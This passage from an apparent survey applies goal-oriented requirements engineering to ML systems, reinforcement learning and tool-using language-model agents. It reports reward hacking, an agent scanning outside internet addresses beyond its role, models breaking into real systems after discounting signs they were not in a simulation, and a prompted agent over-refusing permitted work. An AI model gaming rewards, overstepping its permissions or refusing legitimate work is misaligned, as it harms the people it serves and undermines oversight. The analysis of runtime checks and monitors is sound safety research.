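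*Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems* (Ishikawa and Matsuno, 2020) applies a similar idea to goals. As Yamani and colleagues describe the method, called GORE-MLOps, each goal has one of three states: its feasibility is unknown, an experiment has validated it, or an experiment has invalidated it. Classical KAOS does not need the first state, because an engineer can check whether an agent can realise a goal before anyone builds the agent.

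Suppose the mine's engineers want their network to find 95 per cent of high-water images. The goal's state is unknown until they train a trial model on a few weeks of photographs and update the state according to the result. In an AND-refinement, the parent goal stays unknown as long as any subgoal is unknown and none has failed. In an OR-refinement, one validated alternative is enough to validate the parent. The engineers can use these rules to decide what to try first. If the goals for the pump, the alarm and the evacuation plan all depend on the camera, they should run a small trial of the camera before working on the other parts.

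An "invalidated" verdict means only that one method failed on one set of data. In the police project, a rule learner met the example thresholds on one task where BERT had missed them. A "validated" verdict has the same limitation, and should come with the size and source of the test set. A fourth entry recording what the trial used would make both verdicts easier to interpret later.

Others have arrived at much the same practice. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a literature review, recommends stating some requirements as hypotheses and testing them by experiment to learn what a team can deliver. It adds that some teams build prototypes before they have any concrete business requirement. Alrajeh and colleagues call assigning goals to learned agents "a recurring feasibility check".

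When a trial shows that a goal is not met, the team would like to repair only the weakness that the trial exposed. Ishikawa (2023), presenting a Japanese project on AI that engineers can adjust to specific needs, reports that developers can rarely improve a network's performance in one chosen situation. The project's tools therefore look for the parts of a network that influence a given type of error and change only those. DistRep, one of these tools, repairs each type of error separately and then merges the repairs. This approach is more targeted than retraining on 50 examples, and Ishikawa's group has tried it on an obstacle-detection benchmark that the group defined with industrial partners.

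### Switching repairs while the system runs

Conditions can also change after a system goes into service, and waiting for the next version may take too long. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals* (2017) describes software that measures how often obstacles occur and switches between countermeasures. Engineers prepare all the countermeasures in advance, each with a procedure for turning it on and off.

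To measure an obstacle, the software keeps starting small monitors, each of which follows events from its own starting point until it can answer true or false. Take the obstacle "the sensor delivers no reading for three seconds". After one silent second the answer is still open, after three it is true, and if a reading arrives in between it is false. For each kind of state in which monitors started, the software calculates

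*number of true answers / number of true and false answers*

and takes the highest of these rates, which is the cautious choice. The estimate can jump around at first. In an example with eight observations, it stands at 100 per cent after the first true answer and has dropped to 50 per cent by the last observation. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore want the software to collect enough observations before it reacts, which limits how quickly it can adapt.

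The software then uses the measured rates to recalculate how often each top-level goal is satisfied. If a goal falls below its required level, the software looks for the cheapest combination of countermeasures that would restore it, and chooses the most effective if several cost the same. In their model of a flood-detection system, the top goal has to hold in 80 per cent of cases but holds in only 52. Two countermeasures together raise the figure to 81 per cent, while a combination of four reaches only 77. Adding countermeasures does not always help, partly because some replace the goal they were meant to protect.

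The approach was tested on a simulated ambulance service in Brussels with 15 ambulances and about 100 incidents over four hours. The software monitored 158 obstacles and checked every five minutes whether the goals were being met at their required rates. For instance, when crews began forgetting to press the buttons that report their status, it switched on a component that detected the status automatically. Each of the three test scenarios ended with the goal back above its required rate. In the rush-hour scenario, however, one of the two countermeasures only gave ambulances more time to get from the incident to the hospital, without changing the software.

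Many of the ambulance obstacles are easy to observe, since a query to the dispatching database shows whether an incident has an ambulance, but a learned agent's errors are harder to detect. In the mine, a backup float switch could reveal some of the network's misses afterwards, but if the water rises once a week, the engineers need 59 weeks without a miss to support a recall of 0.95. They could respond much sooner by monitoring a known cause of errors, such as moisture on the lens, and relying on the float switch when it appears, though this covers only the causes they have thought of. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde suggest that machine learning might one day identify new obstacles during operation, but their method doesn't attempt this.

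Anunnaki, a framework by Langford, Zilberman and Cheng (2024), applies goal models and obstacle analysis to systems with learned components. According to Bennaceur and colleagues, it adapts such systems to an uncertain environment but does not use failures to revise the requirements. They present this as a gap that REAL fills. Leaving the requirements fixed could equally be an advantage, because the system then cannot lower them.

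### Fitting the goal to the machine

Two of the three repairs in REAL can restore the relation without making anyone safer. In the braking example, the car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. An engineer could change the requirement to "the car hits at most one child in ten", and the car would meet it. The new requirement would only describe what the car did in those runs, and it might not hold in others. If the true collision rate is 8 per cent, another 25 runs will contain more than two collisions about a third of the time.

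Narrowing the domain has the same effect and attracts less attention. If engineers decide that fog lies outside the operating domain, every collision in fog becomes spurious, and the original requirement holds in the remaining scenarios. A domain description that excludes every situation would make any requirement hold. Bennaceur and colleagues kept the failures in 50 per cent fog because they judged that a car might well meet such fog in use, though a team closer to a deadline could have judged differently.

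The name of an obstacle can also bias the choice of repair. Bennaceur and colleagues call one of theirs "PedestrianSizeTooSmall", which makes a weakness of the detector sound like a property of the child. Their last repair states limits on visibility and clarifies how the braking guarantee depends on a pedestrian's size. The paper does not print the new wording, which matters because a weaker guarantee for small pedestrians would give the least assurance to the group that the car kept hitting.

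Sometimes the requirement is at fault. For example, no camera can detect a pedestrian behind a wall. One sign of an honest revision is that somebody takes responsibility for the cases it removes. If the new domain description excludes fog, a fog sensor, the driver or the operator of the cars must be assigned the goal of keeping the cars off the road in fog. In the mine, the assumption "the lens is clean" becomes acceptable once someone has the job of wiping the lens and the pump has a safe default for when they forget.

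Cailliau and van Lamsweerde accept a countermeasure only if it and the other subgoals together entail a higher-level goal. This partial safeguard stops engineers from replacing a subgoal with something irrelevant. But they allow the higher-level goal itself to be a weakened version of the original, so a longer journey to the hospital can count as a solution. The safeguard would be stronger if the people who commissioned the system named some goals that no repair may alter, such as the government's 14-minute standard for ambulances.

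*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes modelling such commitments as normative goals, alongside the goals for a system's functions and adaptations, and automatically checking for conflicts between them. So far the approach has a proof of concept and an initial case study. A conflict check can catch an adaptation that breaks a normative goal, but not one that only weakens it, because weakening a statement never makes it contradict anything new. For example, "at most one child in ten" is consistent with "hit no children", since a car that hits none satisfies both. To detect the weakening, engineers have to check whether the revised goals still entail the normative one, and in this example they don't.

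Another safeguard is to fix the permitted changes in advance. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde mention work by Souza and colleagues on "evolution requirements", which specify how other requirements may change. For example, the ambulance service might decide before launch that in snow the limit may rise from 14 minutes to at most 18. Nobody could then choose the new limit by looking at the latest results.

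Alrajeh and colleagues suggest keeping goals in the words of the people who need them and recording partial satisfaction separately, with measures such as recall. The police team's goal would remain to find the relevant passages, alongside a record that a model finds 78 per cent of them. Investigators could then see the shortfall and decide whether to accept it.

Without such a record, a requirement can weaken unannounced. For example, the developers of SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake, tested it against a looser limit than the one they had written down. Bennaceur and colleagues leave decisions about requirements to stakeholders and engineers, but their experiment included no stakeholders, so the researchers both set the goals and decided how to revise them. In a real project, someone other than the developers should approve a weaker requirement, and the developers should then have to meet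 it on scenarios they have not yet seen.

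## Can a goal be given to a learning agent as a reward?

An engineer who writes a trigger condition decides when the agent must act, but in reinforcement learning the agent learns this by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward *n* steps away counts for 0.99ⁿ of its value. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, specifies the states, the actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, which the agent doesn't know at the start. Because chance plays a part, the agent maximizes its average total reward over many runs. *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement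 Learning* describes a manufacturer that wants its goals to be, "on average, maximally satisfied in the end".

Giving the goal as a reward suits agents for which nobody can write a trigger. A reward can also depend on things the agent cannot observe, whereas a classical trigger could refer only to variables that the agent monitors. In a simulation of the mine, for example, the program can penalise the agent based on the true water level, even though the agent receives only camera images.

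### An obligation becomes a price

The pump's trigger condition requires the controller to start the pump when the high-water flag is on. Suppose we replace this condition with penalties: 12 for starting the pump, to cover electricity and wear, and 1 for each step of high water without pumping. If high water always lasts 10 steps, starting the pump at once incurs a penalty of 12 and ignoring the water incurs 10, so the best policy never starts the pump. More training would not help, because the agent has already found the behaviour with the lowest total penalty.

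Now let high water last 10 steps in nine cases out of ten and 100 steps in the tenth.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never start the pump | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 |
| Start it at once | 12 |
| Wait 10 steps, then start it if the water is still high | 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 11.2 |

Under the best policy, the agent now waits, although the trigger did not allow waiting. Any penalty above 1.08 per step would make starting immediately the best choice again, but the engineers can calculate that figure only if they know how long high water lasts.

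Setting the penalty very high is not a safe way out, because the penalty also determines how much evidence the agent needs. Suppose the camera image leaves a probability *q* that the water is high for the next 10 steps, and the agent must decide immediately. With a penalty of *c* per step, it should start the pump if

*q × 10c > 12*

The pump starts when *q* exceeds 0.6 for *c* = 2, or 0.0012 for *c* = 1,000. With the lower threshold, it runs nearly all the time, like the always-on controller that Letier and van Lamsweerde excluded.

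The ban on starting the pump when methane is present also becomes a penalty. If the expected penalty for high water is larger, the agent will start the pump anyway. In KAOS, engineers revisit the goals when an obligation conflicts with a permission. With a reward, the relative size of the penalties determines what the agent does, and the engineers may not notice the conflict.

### Rewards attached to requirements

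The closest link between KAOS and rewards is Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh's *Optimal by Design* (2020), which extends the KAOS goal patterns to 14 types of requirement, each with a reward. In its example, one requirement gives a robot waiter 100 points for reaching table 1 within four time units of a request to order. Actions deduct points. Moving to the kitchen, for example, deducts 10 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

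The method adds a small state machine for each such requirement, because whether the robot has met it depends on what happened earlier. A conditional requirement starts as inactive, becomes active when its condition becomes true, and gives its reward when the robot achieves the target. A deadline adds a countdown. If the robot misses the deadline, the only consequence is that it receives no reward.

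The engineers supply all the probabilities and a program calculates the best policy in advance, so the method involves no learning. In a simulation of 100,000 steps, this policy consistently satisfied more goals than a controller that made a plan and kept to it until the plan failed. For instance, it could delay a trip to the kitchen because another table was likely to order soon. This is intelligent behaviour for a waiter, as Elrakaiby and colleagues say, but the mine's trigger was meant to forbid the same kind of delay.

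Paying for each success creates another problem, which their smallest example happens to contain. The requirement is "achieve *x* if *x* is false", with a reward of 100. One action makes *x* true 80 per cent of the time and costs 10. Another makes *x* false and costs 5. An agent that keeps undoing and restoring *x* needs 1.25 attempts on average to restore it, so each round earns

*100 − 1.25 × 10 − 5 = 82.5*

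while an agent that leaves *x* true earns nothing more. Likewise, a controller with a reward for each time it responds to high water would profit from letting the water rise again. Penalising high water removes this incentive. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use the common term "reward hacking" for undesired behaviour that results from badly specified rewards.

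According to *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a realistic self-driving car has to take account of more than 200 requirements, and its designers have to combine them into one numerical reward. They usually do this by trial and error. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, points out that each attempt is slow and costly because the agent has to be trained again.

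Several proposals add structure to reward design. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort, infers their priorities, and generates a reward from them. *A Goal-Oriented Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning* lets engineers describe conflicting objectives without the technical details. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. Their conversation produces a few measurable features, which the method later combines in a weighted sum. This can uncover objectives that an engineer forgot, but the weights still set how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another, and the stakeholder is simulated.

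### From a formula to a reward

Instead of inventing numbers, engineers can write the goal in temporal logic and derive the reward from the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) has a small example, a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can wait on the road or drive to the station, and from the station it drives back. If *p* means "the car visits the station", the goal is

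*(¬p) U (p ∧ ○□¬p)*

U means "until", the circle means "in the next step", and the square means "always". In words, there is exactly one visit.

No reward that depends only on the current move can express this goal as a long-run average. Compare a car that visits the station once and then waits for ever with a car that only ever waits. A single visit has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps, so both cars receive the average reward for waiting. Yet one meets the goal and the other doesn't. The reward needs a memory, and the translation supplies one in four steps:

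1. Turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that follows the car's progress. Here it counts "no visit yet", "one visit" and "too many visits".
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that the agent's state is a pair such as "on the road, one visit".
3. Attach rewards to these pairs. Each step in "one visit" earns 1, and every other step earns 0.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

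The best policy is to drive to the station once and then wait, which gives a long-run average of 1. The agent can learn this policy because "on the road, no visit yet" and "on the road, one visit" are now different states, so it can act differently in each.

A reward machine is an automaton that issues rewards. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule for updating the state after each step, and a rule for the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed showing this machine to the agent, whereas most methods show it only the resulting rewards. The agent can then split the task into parts, or work out from one experience what would have happened in another state of the machine. In the paper's experiments, agents that used this structure needed less experience and found better policies.

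Researchers still follow this route. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) applies it to goals such as visiting three places in order while avoiding a fourth. *Do It for HER* (2026) uses rewards from a richer temporal logic and notes that classical learning methods cannot handle history-dependent rewards directly.

For the pump, the machine would give a reward of 1 for each step until the first violation and 0 for every step after that. The long-run average is then 1 if the goal always holds and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its probability of never violating the goal. Engineers don't have to choose a penalty for violations. But after one violation, the agent has no incentive to keep the mine dry. If camera errors make a violation certain eventually, careful and careless policies both score 0.

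### Where the translation breaks down

The petrol example used a long-run average, but most learning algorithms use discounted rewards. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that discounted rewards cannot faithfully express even "eventually reach the target" or "always stay safe". They require that the translation from goal to reward work without knowledge of the environment's probabilities, and that every policy that maximizes the reward also maximize the probability of meeting the goal.

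An example with invented numbers shows why this fails. One route reaches a target in a single step but succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The other always succeeds but takes 100 steps. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the routes are worth

*0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

so the agent takes the unreliable one. A discount factor of 0.9999 corrects this, but fails in the same way if the reliable route takes 10,000 steps. Alur and colleagues show that no other choice of rewards helps, even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

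Engineers who know enough about the environment can avoid the problem. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) derive discounted rewards from a formula so that the best policy maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. This works only if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment's unknown probabilities.

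Long-run average rewards do better. Alur and colleagues give a faithful translation for "eventually" and "always", but show that none exists for "again and again" if the reward machine's only input is which propositions are true. They left open whether one exists when the machine also receives the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that one does, for every formula of linear temporal logic. It also proves that an agent can learn the best policy in the limit of unlimited experience, but gives no number of steps after which the policy is good enough.

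### What a finite number of trials can establish

For most temporal goals, no method can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples known in advance. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows this using a standard criterion called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With a chosen confidence, the learned policy must come within a chosen distance of the best one, after a number of samples that depends only on those two choices and the numbers of states and actions. The paper proves that a temporal-logic goal can be learned to this standard if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it.

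Their explanation uses two environments. An agent has two buttons and wants to reach state *h*. In the first environment, button 1 leads to *h* with a small probability *p*, and button 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Always pressing the right button succeeds with certainty, but until something happens the agent can only guess which environment it is in. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

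*N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)*

trials. For 90 per cent confidence that is about 1,600 trials if *p* is 0.001 and 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know *p*, no number fixed in advance is enough. The same pair of environments defeats "never reach the dead end", and Alur and colleagues independently proved that "always stay safe" has no PAC algorithm.

The pump's goal is not learnable. Each time the flag goes on, one step is enough to check the response, but the double arrow in KAOS means that the response must be correct in every state, forever. A version of the goal limited to the next 1,000 steps is learnable.

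| Goal | Example | PAC guarantee in any environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The pump responds correctly for 1,000 steps | Yes |
| Eventually | The pump starts at some point | No |
| Always | The pump never fails to respond | No |
| Discounted temporal logic | The first failure comes as late as possible | Yes |
| Discounted reward | Low total cost, with later costs counting less | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | Low average cost per step | No |

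The theorem's phrase "in any environment" includes environments in which a decisive event may be arbitrarily rare. A guarantee is possible again if engineers know a lower limit for every nonzero probability. If they know that the switch obeys every command, the agent doesn't need to learn the switch's behaviour. Yang and colleagues list this kind of knowledge among the ways around their result. Another is an algorithm that reports how far its policy might be from the best one, though the reported distance may be the maximum possible.

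Discounted temporal logic keeps the formulas but changes their meaning. With a discount factor λ, "eventually *p*" has the value λⁿ if *p* first becomes true after *n* steps. "Always *p*" has the value 1 − λⁿ if *p* first fails after *n* steps, and 1 if it never fails. Events in the distant future hardly affect the value, so the agent can learn from finite experience. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves more generally that an objective is learnable if a program can compute its value to any required accuracy from a long enough initial stretch of the run. The 2023 paper by Alur and colleagues turns a formula into a reward machine if all its operators have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

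The price is a weaker goal. With λ = 0.99, a pump that is certain to fail at step 1,000 scores

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996*

A pump that has a 0.001 probability of failing immediately, and otherwise never fails, scores only 0.999. The discounted goal therefore ranks it below the first pump, which will certainly fail, while the original goal ranks it higher. If someone services the pump every 500 steps, the discounted goal may be more sensible.

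### Keeping a limit apart from the reward

Constrained reinforcement learning uses two numbers, a reward to maximize and a cost to limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual problem as

*maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ*

where *R* is the total reward of a run, *C* its total cost, κ the limit and E the average over runs. The engineers no longer have to decide how much a safety violation is worth in electricity.

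For the pump, let the reward be minus the cost of starting it, and let *C* count the steps of high water without pumping. Each episode of high water again lasts 10 steps, and the limit is an average of 1 unpumped step per episode. The agent could wait one step and then start the pump every time, at a cost of 12. It does better to start the pump at once in nine episodes out of ten and ignore the tenth, chosen at random. The average is still one unpumped step, and the expected cost is

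*0.9 × 12 = 10.8*

However, in one episode out of ten, the water stays high for all 10 steps. If the mine floods after five steps, the agent has flooded it while obeying the limit.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the standard algorithms and finds that they all constrain an expectation. One family, Lagrangian methods, adjusts a penalty during training. In the pump example, the penalty would settle at 1.2 per step, where the agent loses as much reward by starting the pump as by ignoring the water. The limit therefore turns back into a penalty, but the algorithm finds its size instead of the engineers.

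Some constraints set stricter limits. A chance constraint requires the cost to stay below the limit in, say, 99 per cent of runs, which is close to a probabilistic goal in KAOS. A state-wise constraint applies at each step, so low cost at some steps cannot offset high cost at others. An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability 1. One way to achieve this is to add the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, so that the agent can act more cautiously as the budget runs out.

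When the limit is zero, limiting the expected cost is as strict as limiting the cost almost surely, because costs cannot be negative and their average is zero only if almost every run has zero cost. If the camera ever misses high water, there may be no policy that can meet this limit.

An agent can break even an almost-sure limit while it is learning, because the limit describes the policy that training is supposed to produce. Training on recorded runs, as in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoids new accidents, but the agent learns only from the recorded situations. Another approach starts with actions that engineers know to be safe and adds others as the estimates of their risk improve. With a sound model of the mine and a reliable water gauge, engineers could also add a shield to block the agent's unsafe actions from the first day of training.

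## How are goals specified for language-model agents that act through tools?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to ordinary programs, called tools, that can look up an order, send an email or run code. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A company that builds such an agent usually starts with a model that someone else has trained, so it specifies the goal through written instructions, rules around the tools, and tests, rather than by choosing the reward.

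### A refund agent in classical terms

A tool call fits the KAOS idea of an operation well. It is a separate step with typed inputs, and software can check its effects in a database. Only the decision to make the call is learned. Take an online shop whose agent can issue refunds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a policy that requires approval before any refund and sets a limit of $42. With an obligation and a result added, the conditions are:

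| Condition | Role | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | permission | ⟦Refund⟧ ⇒ Approved ∧ Amount ≤ 42 |
| Trigger condition | obligation | Owed ∧ ¬Refunded ⇒ ⟦Refund⟧ |
| Postcondition | result | ⟦Refund⟧ ⇒ ○ (PaidOut = Amount) |

A program can check the permission before the call runs, because the approval is in a log and the amount is one of the call's arguments. It can check the result by reading the database afterwards. The obligation depends on whether the shop owes the customer a refund, and the only evidence may be a message that the kettle leaks. The model has to infer "owed" from that message, just as "high water" has to be inferred from the camera's images. As with the mine's guard, software can block a wrong refund more easily than it can detect a missing one.

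The classical consistency rule is still useful here. If the shop owes a customer $60, the agent must issue a refund but is also forbidden to. The shop can resolve the conflict by weakening the obligation so that the agent passes such cases to a person.

### What a prompt leaves out

Developers usually start with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The instruction "Refund faulty goods up to $42 once a manager has approved" covers both the permission and the obligation without requiring developers to define "faulty" in formal logic, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

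Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 developers, who disagreed about what a prompt is. One saw writing it as a requirements decision and another as a technical tweak. Cannavale and colleagues treat it as both. In their theory, Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), teams build, observe and revise in a loop, and a failure often reveals a requirement that nobody had written down. In one project, a log-analysis agent took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. The developer proposed rewriting its prompt. In KAOS terms, the incident exposed a missing permission, which a network rule could have enforced but a prompt could not.

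The researchers coded the interviews in rotating groups of three, found nothing new in the last 11, and asked six participants to check the theory. The interviews are reasonable evidence of how these teams see their work, though the participants were partly a convenience sample. They don't show that the loop produces better agents than writing the requirements first. One participant with a small, well-defined project wrote the requirements first, and they held up.

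AI companies also write general principles for their models' behaviour and use them in training, as in Constitutional AI. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that such training shapes general tendencies but cannot encode a rule specific to one deployment, such as the shop's $42 limit.

Models meet some requirements that their prompts omit. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements and measured how often the outputs met the stated and the unstated ones. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The share was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, but 22.9 per cent for those that apply only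 under some condition, such as warning travellers about the weather. Most rules in a refund policy are conditional, so models are probably less likely to follow them reliably when the prompt omits them.

Compliance with unstated requirements is also more likely to drop sharply when the model changes, even if the developer's prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, outputs became 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim.

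Listing more requirements in the prompt also reduced the models' accuracy on them, by up to 19 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long prompts better. The cause of the fragility remains, however, because a model's defaults depend on its training, which differs between versions.

### Rules checked at each tool call

Engineers can also put the rules in a program that inspects every call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules, in which each rule names an event, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. AgentSpec calls the event a "trigger", but the event only starts the check and doesn't oblige the agent to transfer anything, so in KAOS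 terms this rule is a permission.

A response can also stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or carry out a fixed action. A fixed action can enforce an obligation if software can detect when the obligation applies. For example, one of the rules for self-driving cars sets a minimum following distance whenever the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that controls a household robot. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in a category. The rules prevented every dangerous task in all ten categories, but the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that the rule language can express the necessary rules, but not that engineers would think of them in advance. When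 a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote rules for a coding agent from 75 examples, those rules caught 87 per cent of the remaining risky cases.

ContrAgent, a tool by Xiao and colleagues, checks rules about whole sequences of calls. An engineer writes an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent in temporal logic, and ContrAgent turns each into an automaton. If the agent proposes a $50 refund that would violate the guarantee, for example, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and shows the model which rule applied.

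Obligations work differently. Suppose the agent must confirm every refund to the customer:

*□(Refund → ◇Confirm)*

The diamond means "eventually". An unfinished session cannot violate this formula, because the confirmation may still come. ContrAgent keeps the obligation pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still sends nothing. In a stricter version, the confirmation must be the next action and the tool rejects all others. The shield for the water tank also enforced an obligation by forbidding the alternative, but that agent had to choose an action every second, while a language-model agent can end the session without sending the confirmation.

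The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompted agent was safe largely because it refused too much. When a task had ten or more rules, it completed only 18 per cent of the permitted work. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent.

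The same contracts did less well in a second experiment on recorded sessions from 23 models, catching about 75 per cent of the unsafe sessions and only 55 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover, which even a checker that applies its rules without error cannot catch. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu also work.

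### When should the agent stop and ask?

AgentSpec lets engineers decide in which situations the agent must consult a person. *Regret Dominates Surprise*, by Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), replaces such separate rules with a score that engineers build into a KAOS model before deployment. The score is meant to capture regret, the sense that another available action would have been safer:

*regret = min(1, P × S / T), where P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)*

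Here *n* is the number of recent prompts from the agent to the user. *S* combines how slowly the user responds with how often they refuse or abandon a request. *T* is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as regret accumulates. The agent carries on while the regret score is below 0.6 and must switch to a safer course above that. At a second, critical threshold, a person takes over. A separate "surprise" signal, for observations that the goal model does not cover, can also make the agent more cautious, but a high regret score takes precedence.

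In their example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected five. The score is 0.27 after two prompts and 0.56 after five, just short of the threshold. The formula measures how a person reacts to the agent, which is at best an indirect sign of danger, because a resident who ignores reminders may be ill or annoyed.

Almohammadi and colleagues first tested the method in 100 simulated runs with random events. When the sensor froze, the method had no silent failures, while a baseline that relied on the sensor alone had a silent failure rate of 96 per cent. The baseline had lost its only signal, so the comparison mostly confirms that a second signal helps when the first fails.

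Almohammadi and colleagues then applied the score to recorded runs of seven language models on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. Refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent and those by GPT-OSS-120B from 95.5 to 100 per cent. Refusal rates barely changed for the other five models, which had refused fewer than 7 per cent of the tasks. They conclude that the method strengthens a model's safety training but cannot replace it.

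Even the improvement is hard to interpret. In this test, the place of the user's response time was taken by a severity number for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime. With that number, and the other signals at zero, the score passes the threshold at the second step whatever the agent does:

*0.1 × e^0.3 × 0.5 × 9.5 ≈ 0.64*

A deployed agent does not receive a label marking a request as cybercrime. The scenarios were also all harmful, so the test could not measure how often the method would interrupt legitimate work.

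### When the assumptions are false

The relation *D, S ⊨ R* also applies to these agents, and the domain assumptions *D* can be wrong. For example, an instruction to attack every reachable machine is harmless only if all of those machines are simulated. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

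Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Unlike a pump controller, a language-model agent can notice such evidence, so engineers can ask it to stop when an assumption looks false. However, a network rule that permits only listed addresses would not depend on the model's judgement.

In Xiao and colleagues' definition, a session satisfies a contract if its assumption is false or its guarantee holds, so the agent can't violate the contract once the assumption fails. ContrAgent therefore also blocks actions when it detects a failed assumption, but it can detect only what its checks observe.

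Tools are another source of false assumptions because an agent knows a tool mainly through its description, which may be wrong or incomplete. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines this in three environments that researchers use to test agents. It specifies a contract for each tool and compares the tool's actual effects with that contract. If the shop's refund tool also cancelled the customer's other orders and its description omitted this, the agent could follow every instruction and still cause harm.

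### Contracts with a stated success rate

ContrAgent treats every rule as absolute, which can produce odd results. Xiao and colleagues used it to grade recorded customer-service sessions by Claude 3.7 in three settings. In each setting, the model completed no task four times out of four without breaking a rule, mainly because of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model completed 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks all four times with no violations.

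Bhardwaj and colleagues separate hard constraints, which the agent may never break, from soft ones, which it may break if it recovers soon enough. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters *p*, *δ* and *k* if two statements hold in sessions that meet the preconditions:

- With probability at least *p*, the session contains no violation of a hard constraint.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft constraints that the agent meets falls below 1 − *δ*, it is back at that level within *k* turns.

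For the shop, the refund limit would be a hard constraint and a polite tone would be a soft one. The first statement is a probabilistic goal of the kind Cailliau and van Lamsweerde added to KAOS, and *p* is its required degree of satisfaction.

Such contracts run into the familiar problem of failures that coincide. Bhardwaj and colleagues had pairs of agents carry out 18,000 missions in which one handed its work to the other, and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the missions in which at least one did. Suppose each copy fails in 10 per cent of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 per cent, but with this overlap the figure is

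*0.9 × 0.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.095*

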